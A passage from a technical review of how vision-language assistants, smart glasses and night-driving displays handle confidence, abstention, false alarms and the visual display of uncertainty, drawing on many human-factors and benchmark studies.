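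Other results suggest that the usefulness of word probabilities varies by model and task. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models on images with increasingly thick fog or murky water, and also found that word probabilities carried some information while stated confidence was unreliable. But in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had an average word-level confidence of 99.9% on 2,000 questions and answered only 55.6% of them correctly.

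Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy, at least on average. The method in *VL-Calibration* (2026) reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098 across 13 benchmarks. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that this method lowered the ECE without strengthening the connection between stated confidence and what the models had seen or how they had reasoned. The connection was weakest for the visual evidence. A model might therefore learn how often it is right about a type of question but fail to lower its stated confidence when a particular image is too dark.

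Agreement between repeated answers has a similar weakness, because a model can misread a blurred label the same way every time. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, put each question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times and treated the lack of a majority answer as a refusal. This method was slightly worse than chance at separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones on science questions with images, and only slightly better than chance on questions about long documents.

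### When an assistant should decline to answer

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) notes that researchers treat abstention as a trade-off between coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In the earlier table, showing only the labels with 95% confidence gives 50% coverage and 14% risk. Adding those with 80% confidence raises coverage to 80% and risk to 21.5%. Showing all the labels raises risk to 25.8%.

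*Lost in Contrast* (2026) tests the two reasons a model should abstain from answering. A photograph of a medicine box may not show the expiry date, so nobody could tell the date from it. Or a photograph may clearly show a dish that a particular model cannot recognize, in which case that model should abstain even though another might be able to answer.

Madhusudhan and colleagues tested whether models decline to answer when the evidence is inadequate. They used 2,079 questions and made about half of them unanswerable by hiding, blurring or contradicting the evidence. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable science questions, Qwen 2.5 declined 4.0% and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. When the instructions stressed the consequences of a wrong answer, these figures rose to 42%, 18% and 37%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by 1 to 6.5 percentage points.

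This large change suggests that the models could sometimes tell that evidence was missing but rarely acted on it by default. It also means a developer can greatly change a model's abstention rate by rewording the instructions. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

How often the model declined to answer also depended on what kind of evidence was missing. Under the stronger instructions, with step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of the questions that asked for something unavailable or impossible, but only 26.2% of those for which the researchers had masked or cropped the image. Glasses often produce partial images like these. When a second copy of the model checked each answer, refusals rose to as much as 92% of unanswerable science questions, but accuracy on answerable ones then fell to 39%, from 61% for the model alone.

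### Photographs from glasses and from blind users

Most tests of vision-language models use clear, well-framed photographs. For *WearVQA*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead collected images with Ray-Ban Meta glasses and wrote 2,520 questions about them. More than half of the images were blurred, dark, rotated, cut off, partly blocked or taken from too far away. GPT-4o, the best model in the main comparison, answered 51.5% of questions correctly overall, with 58.5% correct for good images and 45.5% for faulty ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy dropped more, from 42.6% for good images to 26.4% for faulty ones.

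These percentages understate how well the models would do in everyday use, because Chang and colleagues removed questions that all the main models had answered correctly. The grading was also strict about style, so a correct answer could fail for including a greeting.

Surprisingly, GPT-4o was as accurate on low-light images as on good ones (58.5%), while its accuracy was 30.9% on images where the subject was too small. Chang and colleagues suggest that darkness may hide distracting objects and make the main subject stand out. Ferdous's darkest images were probably of much lower quality, since they had only 15% of their original brightness and contained added noise.

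WearVQA measures accuracy, not calibration. It counts "I don't know" as wrong, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to make the assistant guess. *SUPERGLASSES* (2026), another benchmark made with smart glasses, adds the problem of choosing the right object before looking up information about it. An assistant could be well calibrated about the facts and still describe the wrong object.

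A sighted wearer can catch some of these errors. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Successes and Breakdowns in Everyday Smart Glasses Use*, report a month-long diary study in which two of the researchers wore Meta's glasses. One of them asked what kind of bird he was looking at in Central Park, and the assistant replied that the image contained no bird. He could see the bird, so the answer annoyed him but did not mislead him, and he wished the assistant had sounded less sure.

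A blind user often has no such check. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, 87% of whom used AI for visual assistance or would consider it. Inaccurate answers were a major complaint, and respondents often said they struggled to verify what the assistant told them.

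The researchers then tested seven models on questions about 98 videos filmed by blind and low-vision people. The models correctly answered 56 to 78% of questions about colour, shape and number. When the video did not contain the answer, such as what was written on a parcel that never appeared, they were right only 8 to 18% of the time, because they usually made up an answer. They also recognized 52 to 70% of ordinary objects but only 21 to 44% of assistive ones, such as Braille displays, so an average over all objects would hide a failure that matters particularly to these users.

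Telling the models to reply "Not enough information" when necessary helped only partly. Most still got no more than half of the unanswerable questions right. Two improved a lot but also began to decline questions they could have answered. All the models were small and open-weight, so the results may not apply to the larger models behind current commercial assistants.

In Hildebrandt (2026), *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Anders Søgaard, one of the study's researchers, argues that for an assistive tool, declining to answer when appropriate is at least as important as answering. He also says the hardest questions got the most confident answers. The study did not measure confidence scores, so this is better read as a remark about the tone of the answers than as a calibration result.

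### What a developer should report

A developer should publish a table like the one above for each lighting and weather condition and each class of object. The table should give the number of labels, their average confidence and the share that were correct. The developer should report the number of missed objects alongside it, because no calibration measure includes them. For an assistant, the developer should also report how often it declines answerable questions, how often it declines unanswerable ones, and the exact instructions it was given.

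Accuracy estimates are weakest for rare conditions because there are fewer examples. If 38 of 50 night labels are correct, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes nearly 800 labels, each of a different pedestrian, since 800 frames of the same person provide little more evidence than one.

Results should also be reported separately for answers where an error could have serious consequences. Suppose 20 of an assistant's 1,000 answers identify medicines, all with 95% confidence, and 8 of them are wrong. If each type of answer has its own bin, these 20 add only 0.007 to the overall ECE, although they may be the most dangerous answers the assistant gives. Medicines therefore need a separate row in the results, while less serious errors, such as a wrong plant name, can be left in the average.

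All this testing should use footage from the device itself. DXOMARK's *AI-Powered SmartGlasses* compared how well different glasses read text and found that products with the same AI model did not necessarily get the same results, because image capture and processing also matter. A calibration from one pair of glasses may therefore fail on another, or on the same pair after an update to its camera software.

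## Deciding when to mark an object and when to show nothing

Even when the scores are well calibrated, the designer of the night display has to decide whether to outline an object with, say, a one-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian. That decision depends on how rare pedestrians are among the objects the camera picks up, and on how much correct and false outlines matter to the driver.

### Rare hazards, many false marks

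Suppose the display checks 10,000 objects over several weeks of driving, and 200 of them are hazards. At a lax setting, it marks 90% of the hazards and 5% of the harmless objects. Because 9,800 of the objects are harmless, even a 5% error rate produces 490 false marks, compared with 180 correct ones. At a strict setting, the display marks 75% of the hazards and 0.5% of the harmless objects.

| | Lax setting | Strict setting |
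|---|---|---|
| Correct marks | 180 | 150 |
| False marks | 490 | 49 |
| Share of marks that are right | 27% | 75% |
| Hazards missed | 20 | 50 |
| Share of unmarked objects that are harmless | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The lax setting does badly because hazards are rare. If half of the objects were hazards, 95% of the same detector's marks would be correct. A developer who tests on footage full of pedestrians will therefore think much better of the display than someone driving on empty roads. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note the same problem in air traffic control, where well over half of the alarms from some collision-warning systems may be false.

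The strict setting produces 441 fewer false marks but misses 30 more hazards. To judge whether that is a good trade, the designer has to put a value on each outcome.

### A rule for drawing a mark

Let *p* be the probability that an object is a real hazard. Marking a real hazard gains *B* compared with leaving it unmarked, a false mark costs *F*, and any mark, right or wrong, costs *K* in attention taken from other things. The average gain from drawing the mark is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *K*. Drawing nothing gains zero, so the display should draw the mark when

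*p* > (*F* + *K*) / (*B* + *F*)

With *B* = 20 and *F* = 1, the threshold is 4.8% if marks take no attention (*K* = 0) and 14.3% if *K* = 2. These values are illustrative, and *K* in particular is hard to measure.

A designer can use the rule to choose between the two settings. The lax setting draws 471 marks that the strict one does not, and only 30 of them (6.4%) are right. These extra marks are worth drawing if *K* is 0 but not if it is 2, and they break even at a *K* of about 0.34. The lax setting's overall figure of 27% is misleading because it is above the 14.3% threshold only when it includes the 199 better marks that the strict setting would draw anyway.

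Scores near the threshold, here between about 5% and 15%, matter most for this decision. Developers who check calibration only for high-scoring boxes could therefore miss the errors that most affect what the driver sees.

*B* depends on whether the user would have noticed the hazard anyway. Suppose the harm from failing to notice a pedestrian in time is 100 on the same scale. On a dark road, an outline might raise the chance of noticing from 70% to 90%, which makes *B* equal to 20. Under bright street lamps, it might raise the chance from 99% to 99.5%, so *B* is only 0.5. The threshold is then 67% if *K* is 0. If *K* is 2, no probability is high enough, because the attention a mark takes outweighs its benefit even when the mark is correct. Unfortunately, the detector is probably most confident about well-lit pedestrians.

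Part of *K* is the risk that a mark makes the user miss something unmarked nearby. In the experiment with the nuclear device, people missed the device 19 percentage points more often when it was beside a marked target. If missing a hazard counts as a loss of 100, this adds 0.019 to *K* when one mark in 1,000 has an unmarked hazard beside it, and 1.9 when one in ten does. A *K* of 2 is plausible only if unmarked hazards are common or if clutter and distraction do a lot of other harm. *K* probably also rises with the number of marks already on the display. One solution is to draw the most valuable marks first and stop when the next mark's value would no longer outweigh the attention it takes.

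### How reliable an aid has to be

Designers might prefer a simple minimum for reliability, and the usual figure is about 70%. It comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, described in detail by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues in *Separation Management* (2012). Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

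Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the FAA with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies had found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, there would have been no crossover point to estimate.

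How designers define reliability also matters. In these reviews it is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including correct silences. By that measure, the lax night display is 95% reliable and the strict one 99%, but a display that never marks anything is 98% reliable. If correct silences don't count, reliability falls to 26% for the lax display and 60% for the strict one. Rein and colleagues found that a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts met the threshold when they counted a large set of correct silences, but not when they counted none. They also tried the share of warnings that were right, which is closer to what a user experiences, but it did not reliably predict how much an aid helped.

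Theory gives reasons to doubt that any single figure could work. In the model from *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), an aid helps most when it is about as good as the user at telling hazards from harmless objects. A user who relies too heavily on a much weaker aid can do worse than they would alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that an aid contributes little if its information largely duplicates the user's. An infrared camera that detects body heat might therefore help a night driver more than an ordinary camera with a better detector. Even in the block-model experiment by Warden and colleagues, the break-even point was about 59% for one aid and 68% for another.

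Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) tested the threshold directly in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*. They asked 140 people to find and click on tanks in computer-drawn landscapes, where icons floated above suspected tanks. Each person used six simulated systems, which were correct for 25% to 100% of the objects. The systems' only errors were missing icons above tanks for one group and tank icons above houses for the other.

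When some tanks had no icon, people always found at least as many tanks as they did with no aid, even at 25% reliability. But even a fairly small number of false icons made them miss more tanks than they did unaided, although every real tank had an icon. The harm was greatest for distant tanks, which were hard to check. How reliable the icons had to be also depended on whether the researchers measured missed tanks, false clicks or search time. Monfort (2017) found in an earlier dissertation, *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, that the required reliability also changed when people had to identify a vehicle's type as well as find it.

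The comparison between the two groups was not entirely fair. In the false-icon group, houses replaced tanks, so at 25% reliability that group saw nine tanks while the other saw 36. Rarer targets are easier to miss, which could explain part of the difference between the groups. Participants also searched still images on ordinary screens with no time limit. The experiment is still good evidence against applying a fixed 70% rule to every overlay.

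### What false marks and misses do to users

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means doing nothing when it is silent. Frequent false alarms should mainly weaken compliance. Frequent misses should weaken reliance, because users learn to keep searching for themselves.

Monfort and colleagues found the second effect but not the first. People whose system missed tanks spent longer searching and found the task more tiring. People whose system showed false icons searched for less time as the errors increased and became more likely to click on the wrongly marked houses. Monfort and colleagues suspect the clutter made them give up. The two groups reported similar trust, so asking users how much they trust an overlay may not reveal that it is making their performance worse.

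Other experiments give conflicting results on which error is worse. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes one by Dixon and colleagues in which a system prone to false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, and left people worse at a second task than they were with no aid. In two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, however, student pilots did a steering task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. An alarm with 16 false alerts and 4 misses led to better steering and more accurate detection than one with 10 of each, although the pilots complied with it less.

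Base rates may explain some of this disagreement. More than half of the aircraft in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments were on a collision course, so even the alarm with more false alerts was right 72% of the time. Their finding supports accepting some extra false marks, but not a setting at which only 27% of all marks are right.

Whether people respond to an alarm also depends on whether they can check it. Schuler reports experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which people ignored many alarms from an unreliable system when they had no way to verify them. They ignored far fewer when they could check, but went back to ignoring them when another task became more demanding. Similarly, a driver who can look inside a doubtful outline on a quiet road may stop checking at a busy junction.

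Misses can be less damaging because people compensate for them, but only if they know the system misses things. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, found that an alarm prone to misses still helped people at 69% reliability, although they had to work harder and did worse on another task. Monfort and colleagues' participants had practised with a very unreliable system and expected errors. Night drivers would get much less warning of misses, because at the strict setting only one unmarked object in 196 is a hazard, and drivers may never learn about most of the hazards they fail to see. They could therefore keep relying on a display that misses a quarter of all hazards.

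A mark in the wrong place can do both kinds of harm. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, had people check images of chocolate moulds for faulty bars. A simulated AI always gave its verdict, and for half of the experiment a box also showed where the fault was supposed to be. Correct boxes helped, but when the box surrounded an intact bar and the fault was elsewhere, people made more errors than with the verdict alone. They spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often. When a system can detect a hazard but not locate it, a general warning might work better than a mark.

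### Whose costs set the threshold

The rule's result depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose display glasses can label a nearby café for someone walking down a street. A label the wearer wants has a value of 3, an unwanted one has a value of −1, and the attention that any label takes subtracts 2. The glasses should show the label only if there is at least a 75% chance that the wearer wants it.

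Suppose the company running the glasses earns 0.8 from the café for every label it shows. The company counts the wearer's satisfaction and annoyance, because unhappy customers leave, but it ignores the attention each label takes. Its threshold is (1 − 0.8)/(3 + 1), or 5%. Every label with a probability between 5% and 75% then benefits the company but leaves the wearer worse off, on average.

An employer can have the opposite incentive and show too little. For a delivery driver, a warning about a loose step might have the same values as the pedestrian outline, with a threshold of 14.3%. If the company bears a quarter of the cost of an injury and puts *B* at 5, its threshold is 50%. The driver then gets no warning about a step that has a 30% chance of being loose. The company might still show arrows to the right door at a low threshold, because faster deliveries benefit the company.

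Accuracy figures would not reveal either problem. Every café label could be correct, and the glasses could still leave out a rival café that hasn't paid. Developers should therefore publish the threshold for each category of mark, the reasons for it and whether anyone pays for inclusion. A paid label should meet the same threshold as an unpaid one of the same kind.

Letting users set the threshold would reduce the conflict but might not lead to good settings. Monfort and colleagues warn that soldiers who fear missing an enemy may raise a detector's sensitivity until false marks make them miss more enemies. Because trust changed so little in their experiment, they recommend limiting the range of settings, training users, or both. There is much less reason to restrict users' choices in matters of taste, such as café labels.

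### Unprompted marks and marks on request

An unprompted label has to be both correct and wanted. If there is a 90% chance that the glasses have identified a building correctly and a 10% chance that the wearer wants to know its name, the chance that the label is both correct and wanted is about 9%. When the wearer asks "What is that building?", that chance rises to about 90%. The label is also less distracting, because the wearer has chosen the moment. People can't ask about a hazard they haven't noticed, so hazard warnings have to be unprompted, but names, prices and background facts can usually wait until the wearer asks.

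Current models are poor at judging when to notify the user. *ProactEgoMem* (Liao, Kokowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models that processed first-person video and decided every second whether to send a notification, such as a reminder that a tap was still running. The everyday videos contained about one annotated event every 46 seconds, so the models faced the same base-rate problem as the night display. The model that caught the largest share of events in any task caught 79.5%, but only 1.9% of its notifications were correct. The model with the best balance caught 26.6% of events, and 14.8% of its notifications were correct. Some notifications counted as false may have been useful ones that the annotators had not listed, and most of the models were small or not the newest. *EgoPro-Bench* (2026) also found that models tended to respond when they should not have.

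Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when an assistant checks often. An assistant that checks every five seconds makes 720 checks an hour, so a 2% false-alarm rate means about 14 needless interruptions an hour. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, tested assistants that watch someone cook and have to confirm each finished step and point out mistakes. Qwen3.8-Max, a large recent model, raised a false alarm in 53% of the steps that contained no mistake.

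Chen also found that a timer could beat the published systems at flagging mistakes on one benchmark without using the video. It raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step and scored 0.373 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed mistakes and false alarms, while the best published score was 0.27. The timer would not be useful in practice because it never confirmed a finished step in time, but its score shows that an assistant can do well on this measure without responding to the video. Chen then trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording, equally far into a step, where speaking was right at one moment and wrong at the other. This reduced false alarms from 18% of checks to 7%. With one check every five seconds, 7% would still mean about 50 false alarms an hour if the assistant voiced them all.

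Some designs fall between interrupting and waiting for a request. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes PANDALens, a travel-writing assistant that first shows a small prompt at the edge of the view and plays audio only if the wearer shows interest. Another system, ProMemAssist, estimates how much a message would interfere with what the wearer is doing, then delivers, delays or discards it. Under the display rule, delaying a message means waiting for *K* to fall, which works for a café label but not for a warning about an approaching car. If *K* is 2 while the wearer is crossing a road and 0.2 on the other side, the threshold for the café label falls from 75% to 30%.

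Wearers also need more than one way to reject annotations. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) distinguishes between dismissing a message, overriding it and turning off unprompted help. Someone who dismisses one café label may still want to see the next, and turning off all café labels should not turn off warnings about steps.

### Showing that the system is not looking

A windscreen with no outlines may also mean that the software is not searching, for example because mud is covering the camera. The driver needs to be able to tell whether the search is working.

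Showing a small sign while the search is running and removing it when the search stops is safer than relying on a warning light that comes on when the system fails. The fault that stops the search might also stop the light. People are bad at noticing that something has disappeared, so a sound and a brief message such as "Pedestrian search off: camera blocked" should mark the change. The sign should sit away from the road and name what the system is looking for. "Searching for pedestrians" is better than a green tick, which a driver could easily read as "road clear".

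The sign should also depend on whether the search is good enough to be useful, because a detector can keep processing black images without reporting an error. The display could check image quality continuously and turn the sign off in conditions where tests have shown that the detector misses too much. It could also turn the sign off when the detector can catch enough hazards only by filling the view with false marks, as happened when Taylor and colleagues recalibrated a detector for night driving. The driver is then better off with an empty display and a clear message that the search has stopped.

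Glasses that answer on request have a related problem, because the wearer may think the glasses are still monitoring the scene after they answer. Someone who asks "Is the road clear?" and hears "Yes" might step out several seconds later, when the answer is out of date. The glasses could reply "No cars in the picture I just took" and play a short tone when the camera stops.

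## Showing uncertainty in the field of view

When the night display outlines an object that might be a pedestrian, the outline can look like any other or show that the detection is uncertain. An uncertainty display is any visible or spoken sign of how likely an annotation is to be wrong. Such a sign could help drivers decide which outlines to check, but if it is badly chosen, it can lead them to ignore the objects that most need checking.

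### What the system is unsure about

A detector can be unsure about several things at once, and each calls for a different response from the driver.

| Doubt | Example | One way to show it | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anything is there | A dim shape may be a shadow | Dashed outline | Look at it |
| What it is | Pedestrian or cyclist | Broader label, such as "person" | Prepare for either |
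| Where it is | Somewhere along a hedge | Larger outline | Search the whole area |
| What it will do | May step off the kerb | Widening path on the road | Slow down |

A single percentage does not show which judgement it applies to. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, had 26 people in virtual reality cross a street in front of a driverless car. In some trials, a screen on the car showed the words "Pedestrian Detected" and a confidence of 90% or 20%. The researchers meant the figure to convey the car's confidence about the person's intention to cross and about its own decision to give way, but a pedestrian could easily take it for the chance that the car had detected them.

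A display may not need a number to show doubt about an object's class. *AR-CP* describes a method that replaces a list of possible classes with a single broader class. A driver loses little from this, since they would brake for either a pedestrian or a cyclist. The broader class would not help someone asking which of two similar mushrooms is edible.

A general "system unsure" light has another drawback. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) reviews research finding that people tend to form a single level of trust in several aids, so one unreliable function can make them distrust the reliable ones. Showing the uncertainty on the annotation it applies to might prevent this, but Kunze and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the idea.

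The designer also has to choose how many levels of uncertainty to show. Extra levels are useful only if people would act on them differently, and a driver who would slow down at both 60% and 70% does not need to tell them apart. Exact figures can also suggest more precision than the developer's tests support. The display can show uncertainty through colour, opacity, outline type, size, a number, a word or a sound. A sound doesn't block the driver's view and reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere, but it can't easily indicate which of three outlines is doubtful.

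### Colour and urgency

Kunze and colleagues tested 11 visual properties with 46 people. Each property appeared at three levels on a picture of a road, to show how reliably an automated car was steering or braking. People put the three levels in order. A score of 1 meant everyone chose the same order, and a score near 0.5 meant they did not agree on a direction.

Hue, running from blue through purple to red, scored highest, at 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for braking. People also liked it most, rating it 83 and 79 out of 100, while no other property averaged more than 69. The coarseness of a texture scored only 0.52 for braking. The spread of the scores suggests that nearly everyone saw a clear order but that about half saw it reversed, so about half of drivers could mistake a warning on such a display for reassurance.

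People in the study's pilot tests struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability, so the researchers asked participants to sort by urgency instead. For an automated car, urgency rises with uncertainty, because the less sure the car is, the sooner the driver may have to take over. This doesn't hold for pedestrian outlines, where the most urgent case is a person who is certainly standing in the road. If red means "unsure", that person gets a blue outline.

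Urgency also explains a conflict with research on maps. Kunze and colleagues' participants ordered size, lightness, saturation and edge sharpness in the opposite direction to that found by map researchers. Map readers should give uncertain data less weight, but drivers should give more attention to a car the system is uncertain about. Designers who borrow visual cues from maps could therefore tell drivers to ignore an uncertain hazard.

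The experiment measured sorting and preference, not driving. People also saw the three levels side by side, whereas a driver would usually see one at a time and have to remember what the others look like.

### Why a faint outline misleads

Drawing an outline more faintly when the AI is less certain can make the marks that most need checking harder to notice. Checking 100 marks that each have a 50% chance of being right can expose about 50 errors, compared with only about five if each has a 95% chance. People can also misread faintness, because distant objects look paler than near ones and software often greys out whatever doesn't matter. A driver may take a faint outline to mean that a pedestrian is far away or unimportant.

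*Uncertain Pointer* (Tsai, Tacconi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the first problem. It studies what glasses can display when it is unclear which object the wearer means. For example, if someone walking towards a cluster of traffic signs asks "What does that sign say?", the glasses could mark several signs and show which is the most likely. The researchers drew up 25 designs from a review of 120 papers and tested them in two online experiments, in which 60 and 40 people watched simulated views through the glasses.

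In the second experiment, three to five objects had marks of different strengths. People counted the marked objects and then clicked on the most and least likely ones. They made larger counting errors with opacity than with colour, size or text, probably because they overlooked the faintest marks. They were also worse at finding the least likely object with opacity, but the researchers report no such difference for the most likely one. Fading therefore seems to cause errors mainly with doubtful objects. Similarly, Tsai and colleagues left out designs that blur doubtful objects because the blur hides the object the user wanted when the system's first guess is wrong.

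Percentages and size conveyed the levels best, but they covered more of the objects. Size is also harder to interpret because a mark's apparent size changes with distance. People liked outlines best for marking a single object, but outlines were among the worst ways to show levels, probably because a thin line leaves little room for variation. This is a problem for the night display, which relies on outlines to keep the pedestrian visible. The participants watched ordinary screens and had nothing else to do, so percentages may not work as well for someone driving.

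Fading also did badly in a driving study. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) showed 280 people a simulated ride in an automated car. Most saw predicted paths drawn on the road in front of the vehicles as a line, a double line or a widening cone. The paths could turn from blue to red, or fade, as the prediction became less certain. People reported understanding the car less well when the paths faded. According to the abstract, colour conveyed uncertainty best, but the results show no clear winner, and none of the 12 designs did reliably better than showing no paths.

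A dashed outline at full brightness might avoid both problems, since it looks different from a solid one and is no harder to see, but none of these experiments tested it on pedestrians.

### Alarms with more than one level

Human-factors researchers use the term "likelihood alarm" for a warning with several levels, such as one signal for "possible" and another for "probable". The night display in the previous section could apply this idea by drawing the strict setting's 199 marks (75% right) with solid outlines and the lax setting's 471 extra marks (6.4% right) with dashed ones. This would keep all 180 correct marks and show the driver which marks are more likely to be right.

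Under the display rule, dashed outlines are worth showing only if each takes no more than about 0.34 units of attention, compared with 2 for an ordinary mark, and a mark that unobtrusive may be nearly invisible. Drivers would also find that about 15 out of every 16 dashed outlines were false, and might stop looking at them. They would probably be more likely to keep looking if one outline in three were right than if the outlines included every faint suspicion.

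The position of the uncertainty indicator also seems to matter. Kunze and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson of an aid that identified military targets. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the target's identity with the aid's reliability than when it showed them separately. This favours changing the outline itself to show uncertainty over putting a gauge beside it. Other studies that Kunze and colleagues cite found graphics as effective as words or numbers for conveying uncertainty, so the outline need not include text.

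### More trust and better-matched trust

Many studies of uncertainty displays measure how much people say they trust the system. Trust is well matched when it reflects how reliable the system is, so a rise in average trust could make the match better or worse.

In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) followed 50 people over three days. Each morning and evening, participants watched an eight-minute video of a ride through Ulm, Germany, and imagined being in an automated car. Software coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and traffic signs yellow, and put icons above pedestrians to show whether they were likely to cross. It gave no confidence figures, so participants saw its uncertainty only through mistakes such as misplaced colours and flickering icons.

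Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers credit repeated exposure to the uncertainty, but nobody watched the rides without the overlay, so six uneventful trips alone might have raised trust just as much. Everyone also saw the videos in the same order, and the later ones may have contained easier traffic. Of the 25 people who left comments, 10 complained that wrong or unstable marks undermined their trust. One had seen the software mark a statue as a person.

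Colley and colleagues' second study shows how an overlay can improve people's opinion of a system that has not changed. Its 238 participants watched footage of a real ride, with or without the car's own planned path and the predicted paths of other vehicles. A person was at the wheel, and the driving was the same in every version. Showing the car's own path raised trust from 3.41 to 3.71 out of 5. Showing the other vehicles' paths raised ratings of the car's steering from 5.51 to 5.93 out of 7, and of its braking and acceleration from 5.24 to 5.67. According to the abstract, the predicted paths also made people feel safer, but the results section reports no significant difference. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that testing calibration would require comparing systems of different ability.

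In Luo and colleagues' experiment, people had a better opinion of the car when it displayed higher confidence, even though it stopped for them every time and the researchers had made up the percentages. A manufacturer could presumably also win trust by displaying a larger number.

Lower trust is just as hard to interpret, because drivers performed better in one study where the display lowered trust and in another where it raised trust. Helldin and colleagues found in 2013 that a reliability gauge with seven bars lowered trust, but drivers who had it took back control of the car faster and could spend longer on other tasks. In the same year, Beller and colleagues found that a symbol of an uncertain face raised trust, and that drivers who took over had more time left before a collision. Jansen and colleagues report that in a 2022 study by Peintner and colleagues, both bars and percentages lowered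 trust and lengthened interaction times.

### Rejecting wrong marks and keeping right ones

A better test is whether people reject more wrong annotations while still accepting the correct ones. In the toy-block experiment, where five in six arrows were correct, students chose correctly in 89% of searches with a correct arrow and 13% with a wrong one, or about 76% overall. If an uncertainty display made them reject 10 percentage points more of both kinds, their overall accuracy would fall to 70%, because correct arrows are more common. If the display instead raised accuracy with wrong arrows to 43% and lowered accuracy with correct arrows by only two points, overall accuracy would rise to 80%. A trust questionnaire might show the same drop in trust in both cases.

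Doula, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Visualization of Machine Learning Uncertainty in AR-Based See-Through Applications*, came close to this test. They studied displays that show drivers cars hidden from their view, and compared no visualization, the software's most probable answer and the full distribution of probabilities. The visualizations led to comparable speed and accuracy, but participants considered the uncertainty a substantial part of the output and wanted to see it. The kinds of error could still have changed while overall accuracy stayed similar, if people caught more false predictions but also dismissed more true ones.

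Another way to help people judge a mark is to show what the software responded to. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026) built a headset display that lays a heat map over real objects to highlight the parts of the scene that contributed most to a detection. In one example, the software was meant to detect a can of beans, but the map also highlighted a can of pet food. A user who sees the heat concentrated on the label can guess that the detector responds similarly to the two labels.

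Sixteen people with experience of AI compared this display with similar heat maps on recorded, flat images. Thirteen preferred seeing the map on the real objects, even though the reported workload was higher (8.0 against 6.2). Trust did not differ significantly between the two displays. In interviews, some said they trusted the detector more because they understood it, and one trusted it less after finding more of its problems. Both reactions could be sensible, but the study did not measure whether people caught more errors.

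Heat maps seem better suited to developers and inspectors than to drivers. They take time to interpret, and they cover the object that the user needs to see. They can also make a wrong answer look right. If a courier's glasses misread 16 as 18, the map would still highlight the door number, just as it would for a correct reading.

### When to show doubt

Designers disagree about whether to show confidence all the time, show it only when it should change what the user does, or withhold doubtful annotations.

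One argument for always showing uncertainty is honesty, since a display that leaves it out presents everything as equally certain. There is also some experimental support. *Can You Handle the Truth?* (Doula, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) tested windscreen displays of an automated car's uncertainty with 20 people in virtual reality. Drivers were less engaged when the display showed no uncertainty. Showing uncertainty about both the situation and the car's path raised engagement and trust, and the mental load was acceptable.

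A much larger experiment found that a constant display can backfire. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) had 215 people watch entertaining videos on a head-up display in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. One group had a bar beside the video that showed the car's uncertainty, a second had the video pause in uncertain situations, a third had both, and a fourth had neither.

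The bar alone seemed to distract people without prompting them to check the road, according to *Evaluating Head-Up Display Designs for Conditional Automated Driving*, a summary by the company Seeing Machines, whose staff worked on the study. The pauses led people to divide their attention between the video and the road. This effect was stronger when the bar was also shown, perhaps because it warned them of an upcoming pause. The groups did not differ significantly in what they remembered of the videos or in how usable they found the system.

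This is good evidence for linking a display of uncertainty to something the person should do. But pausing a video is a forceful prompt because it takes away what the person was watching, and a night driver has no video to pause. The analysis also looked only at where people directed their gaze, so it doesn't show whether they would have taken over more safely.

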